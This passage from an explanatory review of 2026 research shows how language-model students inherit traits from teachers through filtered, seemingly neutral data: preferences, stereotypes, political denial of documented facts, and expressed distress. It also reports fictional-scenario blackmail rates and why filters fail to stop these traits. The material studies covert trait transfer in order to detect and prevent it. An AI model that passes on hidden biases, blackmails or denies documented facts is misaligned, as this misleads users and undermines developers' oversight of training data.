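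Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new examples, even after 40 passes. Penalties that keep a model close to its original weights made such side effects stronger. The same filtered dataset can therefore be nearly harmless in one training run and harmful in another, so a small trial run is weak evidence that a larger one will be safe.

Feng, Springer and colleagues also found that direct questions can miss most of the effect. When asked for a favourite animal, many student models answered "Qwen", their own model name, but they still mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

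### Related traits and pictures

A student may also acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for colours, cities and animals, and measured how much more likely each possible answer became in the student. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred, and in 508 of those, an answer similar to the preferred one did. Testing a student only for its teacher's known bias could therefore miss a related bias.

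Most of these experiments don't establish exactly what the student learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that when every teacher likes the thing in question, researchers can't tell whether the student has acquired the liking or only the concept. This distinction matters a lot for social bias, because a model that mentions religion more often isn't necessarily more hostile to any religion.

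The effect also occurs in models that process images. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained teachers to choose pictures of one animal, or faces with a feature such as a beard or headwear. The teachers then counted geometric shapes in drawings and answered with numbers from a range that depended on the count. Control teachers saw the same animals and faces but learned no preference. The researchers used only drawings for which both teachers gave valid answers, so the two groups of students saw the same pictures and differed only in the numbers they were trained on. Students of the biased teachers chose the preferred animal up to about 10 points more often, and preferences for facial features could also pass on. A filter that looks for faces or descriptions of people would have removed nothing from this training data.

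### Stereotypes in neutral text

The studies so far show that a trait deliberately given to a teacher can pass through unrelated data. Whether an ordinary social bias does the same is a separate question. In the closest study, *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that teachers deliberately given a stereotype about religion, race, gender or income could pass it on through text even after filters had removed every reference to the group.

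Their controls are more informative about normal development. They measured bias with questions that don't give enough information to answer, so the only correct reply is "unknown". Stories from a teacher without a planted stereotype changed the students' bias score by less than a point on average. Maths solutions had no meaningful effect even when the teacher had one, perhaps because there is little freedom in how to write a solution.

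The result for ordinary teachers is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that ordinary biases can spread. The teacher and student were the same model, so the student already had any bias the teacher had learned from human text and, in terms of the theorem, there was no difference to transmit.

A real test would need a student that lacks the bias. For example, researchers could have the model whose equal-opportunity gap grew to 20 points in Proskurina and colleagues' experiment write about subjects that don't involve people. They could then train one copy of the original checkpoint on that text and another on similar text from the original model, and compare the gaps. A wider gap in the first copy would show that a bias from ordinary training can pass through neutral text.

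Developers can also check a whole dataset for a stereotype before they use it. Cho and colleagues measured whether a model assigns the text a higher probability when a statement of the stereotype comes first. The check flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of the 12 neutral ones. However, someone has to name the stereotype in advance. Methods that prevent subliminal learning during training have had the same limitation, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

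### Transfer between different models

If shared weights are the problem, using a generator from another model family could solve it. In Blank and colleagues' tests, the internal shift that represented a preference in one model did not help predict another model's numbers, which fits the finding that number lists rarely transmit preferences between families.

When the training data is ordinary prose, a bias can pass to a student from another model family despite filtering. In experiments on what Draganov and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher that likes the United Kingdom, for instance, answers everyday requests, and filters delete any answer that refers to the country. The student can still pick up the liking. Shared weights can't explain this, and later work attributes it to faint traces of meaning in the text. For example, a filter that removes "London" may leave mentions of rain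 or fish and chips.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found such traces by looking at whole datasets. They computed an embedding of each answer, subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences. For text from GPT-4.1 with a hidden liking for the United Kingdom, the words closest to this average included "telly", "bloke" and "chap". The method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the bias when the researchers could compare the teacher with a clean version of itself, and 0.46 when they could not, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

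This method can find biases that a filter misses when the filter checks one passage at a time, because it works even if no single answer is suspicious. But it detects only the topic, so a dataset that praises Catholicism and one that attacks it might look the same.

#### Traits that nobody planted

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, studied traits that models already had, including a political bias. The Chinese model Qwen3.5-9B denies about 44% of the documented facts when asked about subjects such as Tiananmen or the Uyghurs. Conmy had it answer 20,000 general requests and trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model from a different family, on the answers. A classifier found only four that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. Even after Conmy removed these, Llama denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training.

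This is the best evidence that an existing slant can survive filtering, and the effect doesn't require shared weights. The cause is unknown. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that answers about politics in general may be responsible. If so, the filter was too narrow and the text was not really neutral.

Stricter filtering barely helped with another trait, the distress that Google's Gemma 3 expresses when users keep telling it that it is wrong. Conmy removed every answer that a judge scored 1 out of 10 or higher for negative emotion, and the trait still passed to the student, a Qwen model. Combining several judges' verdicts nearly doubled the number of deleted answers but lowered the student's average distress score only from 0.68 to 0.63. Google DeepMind researchers report similar trouble with their own models in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, writing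 that filtering fine-tuning data "frequently works surprisingly poorly".

Replacing answers worked better than deleting them. In a third experiment, training on another Gemma model's answers raised a student's blackmail rate in a fictional scenario from about 5% to 26%. Deleting all the role-play requests, about 4% of the data, left the rate at 26%, but keeping them and substituting answers from a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 9%. To correct the political slant, Conmy added 660 questions about China with answers from a more honest model, and the student's rate of denial fell to about 5%. When Qwen answered the same questions, the rate rose to 48%. The correction depended on Conmy already knowing which subject the questions had to cover and which model would answer them honestly.
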